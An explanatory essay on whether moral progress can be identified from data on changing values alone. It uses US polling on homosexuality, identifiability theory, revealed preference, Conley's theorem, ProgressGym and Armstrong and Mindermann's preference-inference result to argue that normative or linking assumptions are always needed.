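# Can moral progress be identified from data on how values change, without normative assumptions?

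## What is a value trajectory, and what would it mean to identify progress from it?

Moral progress is an improvement in what the members of a society believe to be right, in how they treat one another, or in the conditions they live under. Surveys, old texts and statute books provide a good deal of evidence of how values have changed. The American polling company Gallup has asked US adults since 2001 whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable or morally wrong. The share calling them acceptable rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022. It then fell to 64 percent in 2023 and was 62 percent in May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey (GSS) since 1972. The survey asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same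 sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. By the raw counts in the GSS's *homosex* table, about 73 percent of those who answered chose "always wrong" in 1973, 76 percent in 1990 and under 29 percent in 2022.

Readers can agree on every percentage and still disagree about whether this was progress. A reader who sees nothing wrong with same-sex relations will probably say that American opinion improved for two decades and has lately slipped. A reader who believes such relations are sinful will say that it got worse and has begun to recover. A third might think that Americans' opinions followed television and the people they knew, and had little to do with what is right. The question is whether the percentages, or any larger record of the same kind, could show which reader is right without a premise about what is better.

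Historians of morality face this question whenever they call a change an advance. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the philosophical literature, discusses candidates such as the end of foot-binding, the abolition of chattel slavery and the spread of democracy. It also cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought the Enlightenment had left Western societies in a state of moral incoherence. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, argues that if people can identify real cases of progress and regress, they can study how those cases came about and try to repeat or prevent them. Some AI researchers, including those behind ProgressGym, a 2024 framework that draws on centuries of historical text, want systems that follow or anticipate moral change. *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress* (Tiribelli, 2024) calls for AI systems that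 protect a society's moral gains, which requires designers to tell gains from losses.

### Describing how values move

A *value state* is a description of what a society or a person values at one time. Gallup's single figure for 2001 is a very limited value state. A fuller one would add that 7 percent of Americans found polygamy acceptable that year and 7 percent found it acceptable for married people to have affairs. A *value trajectory* is the sequence of value states observed over time. In Gallup's figures, acceptance of polygamy has since roughly tripled, to 21 percent, while acceptance of affairs has changed by one percentage point.

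Researchers choose how much detail to include in a value state, and that choice affects what needs explaining. The national figure for 2026 was 62 percent, but it was 81 percent among Democrats and 35 percent among Republicans. The Republican share had fallen 21 points since 2022, while the Democratic share had hardly changed. The same data therefore show a mild dip if the value state includes only the national average, but a widening split if it includes an average for each party.

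Behind any trajectory there is a *law of change*: the process, possibly random, that produces each value state from earlier ones. Social scientists try to estimate pieces of it. The data scientist Allen Downey, for example, Downey (2023), studied a drop of about 46 percentage points in disapproval of homosexuality in the GSS between 1987 and 2018. Some of it came from older people dying and younger, more tolerant people taking their place. By his model, this replacement alone would have produced a drop of about 12 points. People changing their minds would have produced about 29. (The two figures do not add up to 46 because the model is not linear in percentages.)

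A law of change also supports forecasts. When Gallup's figure fell from 71 to 64 percent in 2023, Downey wrote that he would bet on a rebound of three points or more the following year, partly because of generational replacement and partly because "in general, the moral circle expands." The figure stayed at 64 percent in 2024 and 2025 (Gallup 2025), so the forecast failed. It was still a good empirical claim, and a couple of further polls were enough to test it.

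### Three kinds of record

Repeated surveys are the cleanest source of trajectories because interviewers ask a new sample identically worded questions each time. But they cover short periods. The GSS spans about fifty years, which is brief compared with the history of slavery or marriage. Surveys also leave out people's reasons. A respondent who calls premarital sex wrong may be thinking of scripture, disease or children without stable homes, and as Downey points out in *Sexual morality*, a multiple-choice answer does not reveal which.

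Answers to an identically worded question can also change because the survey method changed. The General Social Survey moved from face-to-face interviews to the web in 2021 and to a mixture afterwards, and people give more socially acceptable answers when an interviewer is in the room. NORC's *What's New in 2022* warns users that shifts in 2021 and 2022 may reflect real change, the new methods, or both. Response rates are also falling. *America's Social Mirror* (2025) reports that NORC now weights its results to match the census. Weighting corrects for who is missing by age or education, but not for other differences between people who refuse and people who respond.

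Dated texts (sermons, novels, newspapers, parliamentary debates) reach back many centuries further, but they leave out most of the population. For much of history few people could write, fewer published, and later generations chose what to keep. The mix of genres also changes. If sermons dominate the surviving record of one century and newspapers that of another, part of the difference between the two records is a difference between preachers and journalists. Words change meaning too, so a change in how often writers praise "honor" or "liberty" may reflect changes in what those words mean as much as changes in values.

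Laws and practices are evidence of what a society enforced and did, which professed opinions may not be. But they change in jumps and hide dissent. According to Baptist News Global, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 61 percent by the time of the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. That decision changed the law nationwide in a day. Newsday (2026) reported that support has fallen from 71 to 65 percent since 2023, while the marriages remain recognized everywhere in the country. A trajectory of laws would show one change and then none. Practices can also change for reasons that have little to do with values. Violence in Europe has fallen sharply since about 1450, and Sauer and colleagues report that the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell attribute this largely to states getting better at keeping the peace.

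### Moral change and moral progress

Everything so far concerns moral change, which a historian can describe without taking sides. Bina (2024), in *Normative Ethics and Agency in Progress*, distinguishes theories of moral change, which describe and explain shifts in beliefs, practices and institutions, from claims of moral progress, which evaluate those shifts. He concludes that any account of progress needs a standard for saying when a later state is better than an earlier one. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, illustrate this with a patient who regains weight. Weighing the patient can establish the gain, but whether it is progress depends on whether it is part of a recovery.

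A *progress criterion* is a rule that ranks value states from worse to better, and so determines whether each change was an improvement. Under the criterion "the more people accept gay relations, the better", the change from 2001 to 2022 was an improvement and the change from 2022 to 2026 was a decline. Criteria are harder to state when value states have several parts. "The more permissive, the better" also counts the growing acceptance of polygamy as an improvement, and many people who welcomed the growing acceptance of gay relations would disagree. Philosophers have proposed more considered rules. Peter Singer holds that a change is progressive if it widens the circle of beings whose interests count morally. Martha Nussbaum measures societies against a list of ten central capabilities, such as bodily health and practical reason, which she thinks a government should secure for everyone.

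*Regress* is change in values for the worse. Like progress, it exists only relative to a criterion. *Drift* is change in values that has no systematic relation to whether they are better or worse. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) uses the word less specifically, for a kind of moral change distinct from revolution and reform.

A long, steady trend can still be drift. Suppose a fashion or an economic pressure pushed opinion in one direction for fifty years, and would have pushed just as hard had that direction been the wrong one. The resulting trend is drift, even if by luck it ends somewhere better. Musschenga and Meynen don't count such lucky cases as progress: an architect who alters a design at random and happens to improve it has not made progress in designing the house. Calling a change drift requires a view of what is better, just as much as the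 other verdicts do, because it is a claim about how the law of change relates to what is better. It is therefore not a neutral verdict to fall back on when the evidence is thin.

Moral progress can also mean improvement in different things. Lumer (2025), in *Moral progress*, separates improvements in moral theory, improvements in moral systems and moral action, and improvements in the world by moral standards, such as longer and more comfortable lives. One kind can occur without the others. A society may condemn cruelty more firmly and practice it as much as before, or grow less violent because policing improved. The surveys and texts above are mostly evidence about beliefs, or about what people are willing to say they believe. Even a convincing argument that Americans' beliefs about homosexuality improved would not show how gay Americans fared over the same years.

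### Identifiability

Suppose somebody picks two numbers and reveals only that their sum is 10. The numbers could be 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or −90 and 100, and hearing the sum repeatedly would not narrow the possibilities.

In statistical terms, the sum is *identifiable* and the two numbers are not. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, credit the economist Tjalling Koopmans with coining the term in 1949, for limits on inference that remain even with infinitely many observations. A standard definition, which Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, take from the literature on causal inference, runs as follows. Let $P(M)$ be the distribution of observations that a model $M$ of the world implies, and let $Q(M)$ be the quantity of interest. Given a set of assumptions $A$,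 the quantity $Q$ is identifiable if, for any two models $M_1$ and $M_2$ that satisfy $A$,

$$P(M_1) = P(M_2) \Rightarrow Q(M_1) = Q(M_2).$$

An answer can be identified from data only if all models that no data could tell apart agree on it. For example, suppose we observe only the sum of two numbers. The pairs (3, 7) and (4, 6) both add to 10 but have different first numbers, so the first number cannot be identified.

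Whether a quantity is identifiable depends on the assumptions $A$. If we assume that the two numbers are equal, both are identifiable, and each is 5. If we assume only that neither is negative, each must lie between 0 and 10. Narrowing a quantity to a set of possible values is called *partial identification*, and it is often the best that credible assumptions allow.

Research on values already has a problem of this sort. A person's age is roughly the survey year minus the birth year, so if opinion changes steadily, different combinations of age, birth-year and survey-year effects fit the data equally well. A NORC report on trends in 276 repeated GSS questions leaves age aside for this reason. Downey's split between changed minds and generational replacement also depends on leaving age out, which he did after looking for an effect of aging and seeing no sign of one. That is a reasonable judgment,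 but interviewing more people would not have removed the need for it.

Having too little data is a different trouble, and a milder one. When Gallup's figure dropped seven points in 2023, Downey reckoned that most of the drop was ordinary year-to-year variation and a return to trend, leaving one or two points that might be real. Nobody could be sure from one poll. Three more polls at 64, 64 and 62 percent have made a passing blip much less likely. Whether the fall was *regress* is another matter, and it is hard to see what a fourth poll would contribute. (The gap runs the other way too. Maclaren and Nicholson show that some identifiable quantities are nearly impossible to estimate in practice, because tiny errors in the data produce huge errors in the answer.)

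For moral progress, a "model" in the formal definition must specify both how values changed and which criterion of progress is correct. The observations are the trajectory, and the quantity of interest is whether the change was an improvement. Progress is identifiable from trajectories if any two models that imply the same trajectory also imply the same answer to whether it was an improvement.

### Normative assumptions

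Whether they agree depends on which assumptions $A$ includes. Some candidates are empirical, such as the assumption that respondents answer honestly. Others are *normative assumptions*, which are premises about what is better, or about whose judgment or which process to trust about what is better. Observation alone cannot establish these premises. David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is the best-known reason for thinking that such premises exist.

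Normative assumptions vary greatly in strength. Lumer adopts a strong one, that the well-being of individuals is the only thing of intrinsic moral value. With good enough measurements of well-being and a rule for adding them up, one could use this assumption to rank nearly any two societies, but many philosophers reject it.

A much weaker premise would be that, other things equal, people who know somebody affected by a moral rule are better judges of the rule than people who do not. This premise ranks very little by itself, and people with quite different moral outlooks could accept it, but it has some bearing on the Gallup series. Downey cites Pew Research Center surveys in which Americans with a gay friend or relative were more likely to support gay rights. The surveys show that acquaintance and tolerance are correlated, and a good experiment might show that one causes the other. Neither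 could show that acquaintance improves people's judgment about homosexuality rather than making them partial to their friends.

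## Why does any observed trajectory fit infinitely many progress criteria, and would more data help?

A value trajectory is not enough to identify progress without a normative assumption. The proof is short and has no moral content. It applies to survey percentages, coded sermons and even a complete transcript of everything a society ever said about right and wrong, provided that the observed value states all differ from one another.

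### The fitting result

One way to write down a progress criterion is to give every possible value state $s$ a score $u(s)$, with higher scores for better states. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_T$ be the observed states in order of date. The criterion fits the trajectory if the score rises at every step:

$$u(s_1) < u(s_2) < \dots < u(s_T).$$

When the observed states all differ, anyone can build such a criterion by giving $s_1$ a score of 1, $s_2$ a score of 2, and so on up to $T$. Every observed step is then an improvement. States the society never visited can have any scores, since fit depends only on the visited ones.

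Many of these scorings rank the states in the same order, as when one simply doubles every score in another. But infinitely many different rankings also fit. If a percentage can take any value from 0 to 100, infinitely many states remain unvisited, and they can be ranked above, below and between the visited ones in infinitely many ways.

Negating every score gives the mirror criterion, under which the same record is an unbroken decline. A record of $T$ states has $T-1$ steps, so there are $2^{T-1}$ ways to mark each step as an improvement or a decline. For each one, we can construct a criterion that produces it by giving the first state any score, then raising or lowering the score at each step to match.

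Progress is therefore not identifiable. The true law of change, whatever it is, implies exactly the same observations whether it is paired with $u$ or with $-u$, but switching the sign turns every improvement in values into a decline.

In the General Social Survey, the share answering that homosexuality is "always wrong" went from 73 to 76 and then to about 29 percent. Any criterion that ranks 73 as worst, 76 as better and 29 as best fits these readings, however it ranks the other percentages. If value states are whole-number percentages, there are 101 of them, and about $1.6 \times 10^{159}$ strict rankings (rankings without ties) fit.

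Hardly anyone holds a view like that, but requiring a criterion to be continuous, so that nearly identical states get nearly identical scores, would not exclude it, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite number of points. Assuming that if less condemnation is better at one level, it is better at every level would exclude it. This is a mild normative assumption, and for a single percentage it leaves just two strict criteria, "the less condemnation the better" and "the more condemnation the better". These two rank states in opposite orders, and the dispute about homosexuality was already between them, so the assumption does not settle it.

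### Counting the rankings

Suppose only five value states are possible, A to E, and a society visits A, B and C in that order. There are $5! = 120$ strict rankings of the five states. A, B and C can stand in six relative orders, each equally common, so $5!/3! = 20$ rankings fit the trajectory as progress by placing A below B and B below C. Another 20 make both steps declines, and the remaining 80 make one step an improvement and the other a decline. The 20 that fit differ only in where they place D and E, so a move from C to either state would be progress under some of them and decline under others.

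Next, the society moves to D. The 20 rankings that fit so far place D in any of four positions and, for each of these, E in any of five.

| Place of D in the ranking | Number of rankings | Move from C to D |
|---|---|---|
| Below A | 5 | Decline |
| Between A and B | 5 | Decline |
| Between B and C | 5 | Decline |
| Above C | 5 | Improvement |

So the move is an improvement under 5 of the fitting rankings and a decline under the other 15. Someone trying to be neutral might give all 120 rankings the same prior probability. If they then learned, from whatever source, that the first two steps were improvements, they would have to consider a third improvement only 25 percent likely.

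The same calculation works for a record of any length. If each of the first $T$ states was better than the one before, the latest is the best so far, and a new state has to beat it to count as an improvement. Under the uniform prior, each of the $T+1$ states is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the new state is an improvement is $1/(T+1)$. After nine steadily improving states, that chance is 10 percent.

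This is odd for a neutral prior, since it makes a decline more probable the longer progress has lasted. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic way to forecast whether a run will continue, also claims to start from ignorance, treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After $T-1$ successes in a row, it gives another success a probability of $T/(T+1)$, which is 90 percent where the uniform prior over rankings gave 10. Ignorance about rankings and ignorance about success rates are different assumptions, and neither comes from the trajectory. A prior that favors simple criteria is also an assumption, because simplicity depends on the vocabulary, as Nelson Goodman's invented color word "grue" shows. Such a prior would also do little to separate a criterion from its mirror, since the two are about equally simple.

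### Weighted sums

A criterion that gives each trait a weight and adds up the weighted values is closer to most real views about progress than an arbitrary list of states. In an example with invented figures, a society runs four surveys and records the percentage of people who accept divorce and the percentage who feel bound to support their aging parents.

| Survey | Accept divorce | Feel bound to support parents |
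|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 60 |
| Second | 35 | 55 |
| Third | 55 | 50 |
| Fourth | 60 | 40 |

With weights of $(1, 0)$, only acceptance of divorce matters, and more of it is better. With weights of $(1, 1)$, both traits are good, and a percentage point of each counts equally. With weights of $(-1, -1)$, both are bad, again equally. The change in score at each step is the sum of the changes in the two traits, each multiplied by its weight.

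| Weights (divorce, parents) | First to second | Second to third | Third to fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | +15 | +20 | +5 |
| $(1, 1)$ | +10 | +15 | −5 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | −10 | −15 | +5 |

Under both the weights $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, values improved over the first two steps. In the third step, acceptance of divorce rose by 5 points while the sense of duty to parents fell by 10, so values improved under $(1, 0)$ but declined under $(1, 1)$. The verdict on that step depends on the relative weight given to each. Under $(-1,-1)$, values declined in the first two steps and recovered in the third.

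Even people who think both traits are good can disagree about whether the record shows progress. Suppose the weight on divorce is 1 and the weight on supporting parents is $b$. If $b$ is below one half, all three steps are improvements. Between one half and 3, only the last step is a decline. Between 3 and 4, only the middle step is an improvement, and above 4 every step is a decline. A modern liberal who sets $b$ below one half and a Confucian who sets it above 4 could therefore agree on which traits are good and on every survey figure, yet disagree about whether each step was progress. Surveys could ask respondents how they weigh the two traits against each other, but the answers would then be part of the value state, and the data would not settle whether a change in them was for the better.

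Limiting criteria to weighted sums rules out some patterns of improvement and decline. Three steps allow eight patterns, but weights on two traits can produce only six of them here. No weights make the first step an improvement and the other two declines, or the reverse. The restriction rules out less as value states become more detailed. If no step is a weighted combination of the others, we can choose any pattern and find weights that produce it by solving one linear equation per step.

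Researchers want detailed value states. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on texts from each of nine centuries, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and summarized the values each model expressed as 19 numbers. The nine centuries give eight steps, each of which could count as improvement or decline, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible histories. Because a weighted sum of the 19 numbers has more weights to choose than steps to fit, each history has some set of weights that produces it, unless one step happens to be a weighted sum of the others.

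Weighted sums also show that a forecast of progress depends on the class of criteria used. Suppose a fifth survey in the invented society finds 65 percent and 30 percent, so that the fourth step is the same as the third. Any weighted sum under which the third step is an improvement must also make the fourth an improvement. Under the uniform prior over rankings, by contrast, if the first four states are ranked in improving order, the fifth has a one-in-five chance of being a further improvement.

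### What a record can refute

A record can rule out the claim that values improved at every step, but only if the society returned to an earlier value state. If values go from A to B and back to A, unbroken improvement would require $u(A) < u(B) < u(A)$, which no scores satisfy. If all the states differ, the fitting proof gives a criterion by which every step is an improvement. A return also rules out unbroken decline, for the same reason, but it leaves open whether B was a brief advance or a brief lapse.

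Even a return to an earlier state can't refute the weaker claim that values never got *worse*, because no step is a decline if every state has the same score.

Consumer theory has a close parallel. Economists ask whether a list of purchases could come from a shopper who always buys their favorite of the options they can afford. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that, without further conditions, any list could, because a shopper who is indifferent between everything could have bought anything. So economists add a condition, such as that more of every good is better. Suppose a shopper buys four apples when four loaves cost half as much, and the next week buys four loaves when four apples cost half as much. If more is better, the first purchase implies that the shopper prefers the apples and the second that they prefer the loaves,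 so no consistent preference explains both.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if the purchases contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, some increasing utility function (a score for each bundle of goods) explains them all. The function can also be continuous and concave, which roughly means that extra units are worth less and less. Hal Varian later turned the theorem into a practical test that economists run on household data. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes that when the purchases do not rank two bundles, a preference that explains the data can favor either one. Similarly, progress criteria that fit an observed trajectory can rank value states it never visited in either order.

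The parallel with the shopper fails because the shopper chose one bundle when another was affordable. If we assume that people buy what they prefer, the purchase shows which of the two the shopper preferred. Americans did not choose their 2022 opinions over their 1990 opinions in this way, so the comparison "later is better" comes entirely from the hypothesis being tested. The record only shows whether that comparison is consistent.

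Passing a consistency test is weak evidence when failure was hardly possible. Echenique, Lee and Shum, who studied supermarket purchases, note that tests for cycles have little power when expenditure varies a lot relative to prices. A household that gets richer every year can always afford what it bought before, and it will almost never produce a cycle, however erratic its tastes. Similarly, moral opinion that moves steadily in one direction never returns to an earlier state, so it passes the test whether the direction is good, bad or neither.

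Whether a record contains a return depends partly on how researchers code it. Gallup's rounded figure stayed at 64 percent for three polls, although the unrounded shares probably moved a little. Rounding and averaging can also make a society seem to return to an earlier state when it has only come close. If researchers treat the national figure as the whole value state, a fall to 62 percent may return the country to a state it passed through on the way up. If they add separate figures for Democrats and Republicans, there may be no return, because the parties were closer together the first time.

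Coarse coding can also hide a real return to an earlier value. The share of Americans calling homosexuality "always wrong" must have passed 73 percent again as it fell from 76. A record of only whether a majority condemned homosexuality would show neither the rise nor the return. But a sufficiently detailed description never repeats. If it includes the date, or the number of people who have read a particular novel, every record fits some story of unbroken improvement.

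For weighted sums, a record can refute unbroken improvement without an exact return. Suppose that in the invented society the survey after $(60, 40)$ had found $(50, 45)$, a state that had not occurred before. The four steps are then $(15,-5)$, $(20,-5)$, $(5,-10)$ and $(-10,5)$. Taking the first step three times, the third once and the last five times gives

$$3(15,-5) + (5,-10) + 5(-10,5) = (0,0).$$

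If some weights made all of these steps improvements, they would have to assign a positive score to making no change at all. No weights can do this, so the hypothesis fails. This makes the hypothesis more testable, but the test depends on the normative assumption that the worth of a value state is a weighted sum of its traits. Even then, the test can reject only the claim that *every* step was an improvement, and it cannot identify which steps were not.

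### Longer, wider and complete records

In the five-state example, a longer record narrows the possible rankings because we count only those in which every change is an improvement. Of the 120 rankings, 20 meet this requirement after three states, five after four, and one after all five. That one ranking is simply the list of states in order of date. Without the requirement, all 120 rankings remain compatible with the full record.

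Data from many societies have the same problem. If one society moves from A to B and another from B to A, any strict ranking makes one move an improvement and the other a decline, but comparing the moves does not show which is which. If a hundred societies all move from A to B, any criterion by which they all improved can be reversed to give one by which they all declined.

Recording people's reasons as well as their choices would help describe a change in values correctly, but the reasons would not by themselves show that the change was progress. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines how people's moral preferences shift over time, argues that methods relying on choices alone cannot reveal how and why people changed. Asking for reasons would help to distinguish somebody who has adopted a new value from somebody who answered carelessly. But recorded reasons become part of the value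 state, and the fitting proof applies to this longer description too. Anyone who concludes that a change was progress because people made it for certain reasons needs a premise about which reasons make for better values.

A theorem by the mathematician Charles Conley extends the fitting result to the case where social scientists know the entire law of change, and so can say what would follow from any value state, including those that no society has ever been in. Franks (2017), in *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions*, proves it for a deterministic law that is continuous and reversible, on a space of states that is bounded and includes its edges, as the range from 0 to 100 percent does. A state is *chain recurrent* if the law can bring it back to itself with the help of nudges, however small those nudges have to be. Conley showed that there is always a continuous score that falls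 strictly at every step from a state that is not chain recurrent. Such a score is called a Lyapunov function, and one example is the energy of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl with friction. Liu (2007), in *The random case of Conley's theorem*, obtained a similar result for laws that involve chance.

Reversing the sign of a score that always falls gives a score that always rises. So a complete law of how values change fits universal decline and universal improvement equally well, except in the recurrent states, where values cycle or stay the same and the scores indicate neither. Someone who knew this law could forecast moral opinion for centuries, but couldn't tell from it whether values were moving toward anything good.

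*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) fitted a score of this kind to simulated worlds by training a neural network to assign numbers to states so that the numbers rise, on average, as time passes. In a room where a robot moves at random, vases break and do not mend themselves, so states with more broken vases receive higher scores. The paper proposed subtracting from the robot's reward whenever the score rose, to discourage irreversible damage, and rewarding moves that lowered the score, to encourage the robot to do difficult things. The score tracks which states tend to come later, and the researchers had to supply the judgment that broken vases are bad.

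They also noticed that the direction of the fitted score depends on whose behavior generates the data. Records of someone who practices kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, would contain many changes from broken to whole, so a score fitted to them could rank a whole vase above a broken one. Where changes occur equally often in both directions, the fitted score stays level.

### Why the likelihood is flat

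A Bayesian may reply that checking only whether criteria are consistent with a record is too crude a test, since evidence can make one hypothesis more probable than another without refuting either. Perhaps a long, orderly trajectory at least raises the probability that values improved.

Let $\theta$ be the law of change, $c$ the correct progress criterion and $D$ the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data given a hypothesis. If the correct criterion has no effect on how values change, then

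$$P(D \mid \theta, c) = P(D \mid \theta).$$

For a given law, the likelihood is the same whichever criterion is correct. Statisticians call such a likelihood flat in $c$. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Multiplying them all by the same number changes nothing, so

$$p(c \mid \theta, D) = p(c \mid \theta).$$

If a person's beliefs about what is better are also independent of their beliefs about how values change, then the posterior equals the prior, $p(c \mid D) = p(c)$, however many observations they have. This would hold even if they knew $\theta$ exactly.

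The argument is a special case of a standard result. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that once the identifiable part of a model is given, the data do not revise beliefs about the rest. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, writes that there is "no Bayesian free lunch" because, although a Bayesian can always run the analysis with a proper prior, the posterior for some quantities will be the same as the prior.

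Macroeconomists face the same problem when different combinations of underlying shocks can produce the same movements in prices and output, so the data cannot separate them. *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021) warns that conclusions may then be sensitive to the choice of prior even with unlimited data. As one remedy, *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) recommends that policymakers use every prior that the stated assumptions allow and look at the whole range of conclusions. Applied to moral progress without a normative assumption, this method would be honest but unhelpful, because the probability that a given change was an improvement would range from 0 to 1 no matter how much survey data we collected.

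### Linking assumptions

Data can change beliefs about progress if those beliefs already depend on how values change. A *linking assumption* is a premise that creates this dependence, such as "later values tend to be better" or "people who discuss a moral question freely tend to get closer to the right answer". Florens and Simoni describe the general mechanism, in which a person's prior beliefs about an identifiable quantity and a non-identifiable one are dependent, so learning about one also informs beliefs about the other.

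This can have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that more acceptance of some practice is better and that less is better. Suppose also that opinion moves toward whichever is better 60 percent of the time, independently at each survey. Acceptance then rises eight times in a row. That is $(0.6/0.4)^8 \approx 26$ times as probable if more acceptance is better than if less is, so the probability that more is better goes from 50 to about 96 percent.

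The trajectory amplifies whatever assumption we start with. If we assume 40 percent instead of 60, the same eight rises lower the probability to about 4 percent, and if we assume 50 percent, the probability stays at 50.

The 60 percent figure cannot itself come from the data, because a long record in which acceptance rises in 60 percent of cases fits two explanations equally well. Either more acceptance is better and opinion moves toward the better 60 percent of the time, or less acceptance is better and opinion moves toward the better only 40 percent of the time. Suppose someone gives the 60 percent figure an 80 percent chance of being right and the 40 percent figure a 20 percent chance. Eight straight rises take this person from 50 to about 78 percent confidence that more acceptance is better. If the record grows without limit and 60 percent of the moves are upward, that confidence settles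 at 80 percent. In this set-up, a person cannot end up more confident in the criterion than they were in the linking assumption at the start.

Some people will reject the premise that the correct criterion has no effect on how values change, because they think, for example, that slavery's wrongness helped turn people against it. They may be right, but the claim that people respond to moral truth is itself a linking assumption. The trajectory does not establish it, because a law of change with the same probabilities but no such response would produce the same records.

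Social scientists often add a premise to identify what the data alone cannot. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes how researchers try to recover a decision-maker's goals from a log of decisions. Many different reward functions lead to the same decisions, and nobody can separate them "regardless of how rich the data is". Economists usually fix the reward of one option in each situation, such as replacing the engine in a well-known study of bus maintenance, and then infer the other rewards from the log. They assume the fixed reward as part of the model rather than estimating it from the decisions.

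Linking assumptions about history predate these statistics. One example is the Enlightenment view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that history tends toward freedom. People who accept this view can treat the direction of history as evidence about what is better, unlike people who think history is a series of accidents. The Blog of the APA separates two questions that such views conflate, namely what the criteria for moral progress are and whether developments have met them. A trajectory is direct evidence about whether developments have met a given criterion, but it is evidence about which criterion is correct only with a linking assumption.

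ProgressGym builds a linking assumption into a scoring rule. In one of its tasks, an AI system is shown how values changed up to a certain century, and it scores higher the closer its own values come to those of later centuries, with more distant centuries weighted more heavily. Qiu and colleagues call this score a "measure of progress", which is sensible if later values tend to be better. Otherwise, the score measures how well the system anticipates change. The blog post *Whither Moral Progress?* observes that even a random walk looks like progress when judged by closeness to its endpoint. If the nine centuries were put in reverse order, the same formula would reward a system for approaching the values of the thirteenth century.

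## What does the impossibility of inferring preferences from behaviour add?

A man who says he wants to quit smoking lights a cigarette every morning. He may want to smoke, or he may want to quit and lack the willpower. His behavior is the same either way, so anyone who infers his wishes from it must first assume something about how well he acts on them.

Many people believe that societies respond to what is right, but slowly and with lapses. The argument for a flat likelihood assumed no response at all. Work on inferring preferences from behavior deals with the harder case, in which societies do respond but nobody knows how well.

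Much of this work belongs to *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers specify a numerical reward and train a system to maximize it. In the inverse problem, they observe somebody's behavior and try to infer the reward behind it, often so that machines can learn what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without assumptions about how rational the person is.

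### Any reward fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The *reward* $R$ is what the person wants, written as a number between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation. The *planner* $p$ is everything that turns wants into actions, including foresight, habits, biases and mistakes. Given a reward, the planner returns a *policy* $\pi$, which lists what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with an observed policy if

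$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer in this model already knows the whole policy and can predict the person perfectly. Even so, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$, because $p$ can be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. The smoker's behavior is therefore compatible with a wish to smoke, a wish to quit, or even a wish to own as many spoons as possible, if he is very bad at pursuing it.

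Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is that doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged, which is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. The second comes from limited observation and matters more, since someone who always takes the bus may like buses or may have no car. If the person acts rationally, watching them in enough different environments resolves this second ambiguity. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found would remain even if we knew what the person would do in every situation.

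The ambiguity matters to anyone who has to act on the inferred reward. Suppose a machine follows a policy $\pi$ on a person's behalf. Its *regret* under a reward $R$ is how much less it earns than the best policy would:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi},$$

where $V_R^{\pi}$ is the total reward that $\pi$ earns on average and $V_R^{*}$ is the most that any policy could earn. Drawing on earlier work about corrupted reward signals, Armstrong and Mindermann report that whatever policy the machine follows, some reward makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

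To see why, let $R$ be the reward with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and let $M$ be the size of that gap. Under $-R$, the best and worst policies change places. The machine's regret under $R$ is how far its policy scores below the best one, and its regret under $-R$ is how far the same policy scores above the worst one, as measured by $R$. These add up to $M$, so at least one of them is $M/2$ or more. A machine that does not know whether the smoker wants his cigarettes fetched or hidden can toss a coin and expect half of the worst possible regret, and without further information no policy can guarantee less.

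A similar bound limits how often a procedure can give the right answer. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two worlds that produce exactly the same archive about a person but differ in which action the person would prefer. A procedure that sees only the archive gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so however long the archive is, it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. If the two answers are "progress" and "decline", a historian who relies on the record alone cannot guarantee better than 50% accuracy.

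### From a person to a society

Armstrong and Mindermann write about individuals, not moral history, so applying their theorem to moral history goes beyond what they claim. The reward becomes the progress criterion $c$, and the planner becomes a *response process* $\rho$, which is how a society responds to what is better. Given a criterion, the response process returns a law of change $\theta$, so that $\rho(c) = \theta$. The one-line proof still works. For any law of change $\theta$ and any criterion $c$, let $\rho$ be the process that returns $\theta$ whichever criterion is correct.

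Conley's theorem already implied that we cannot tell from a complete law of how values change whether they are moving toward anything better. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, applied to history, implies that also assuming the society responds to what is better does not help unless we can say how it responds.

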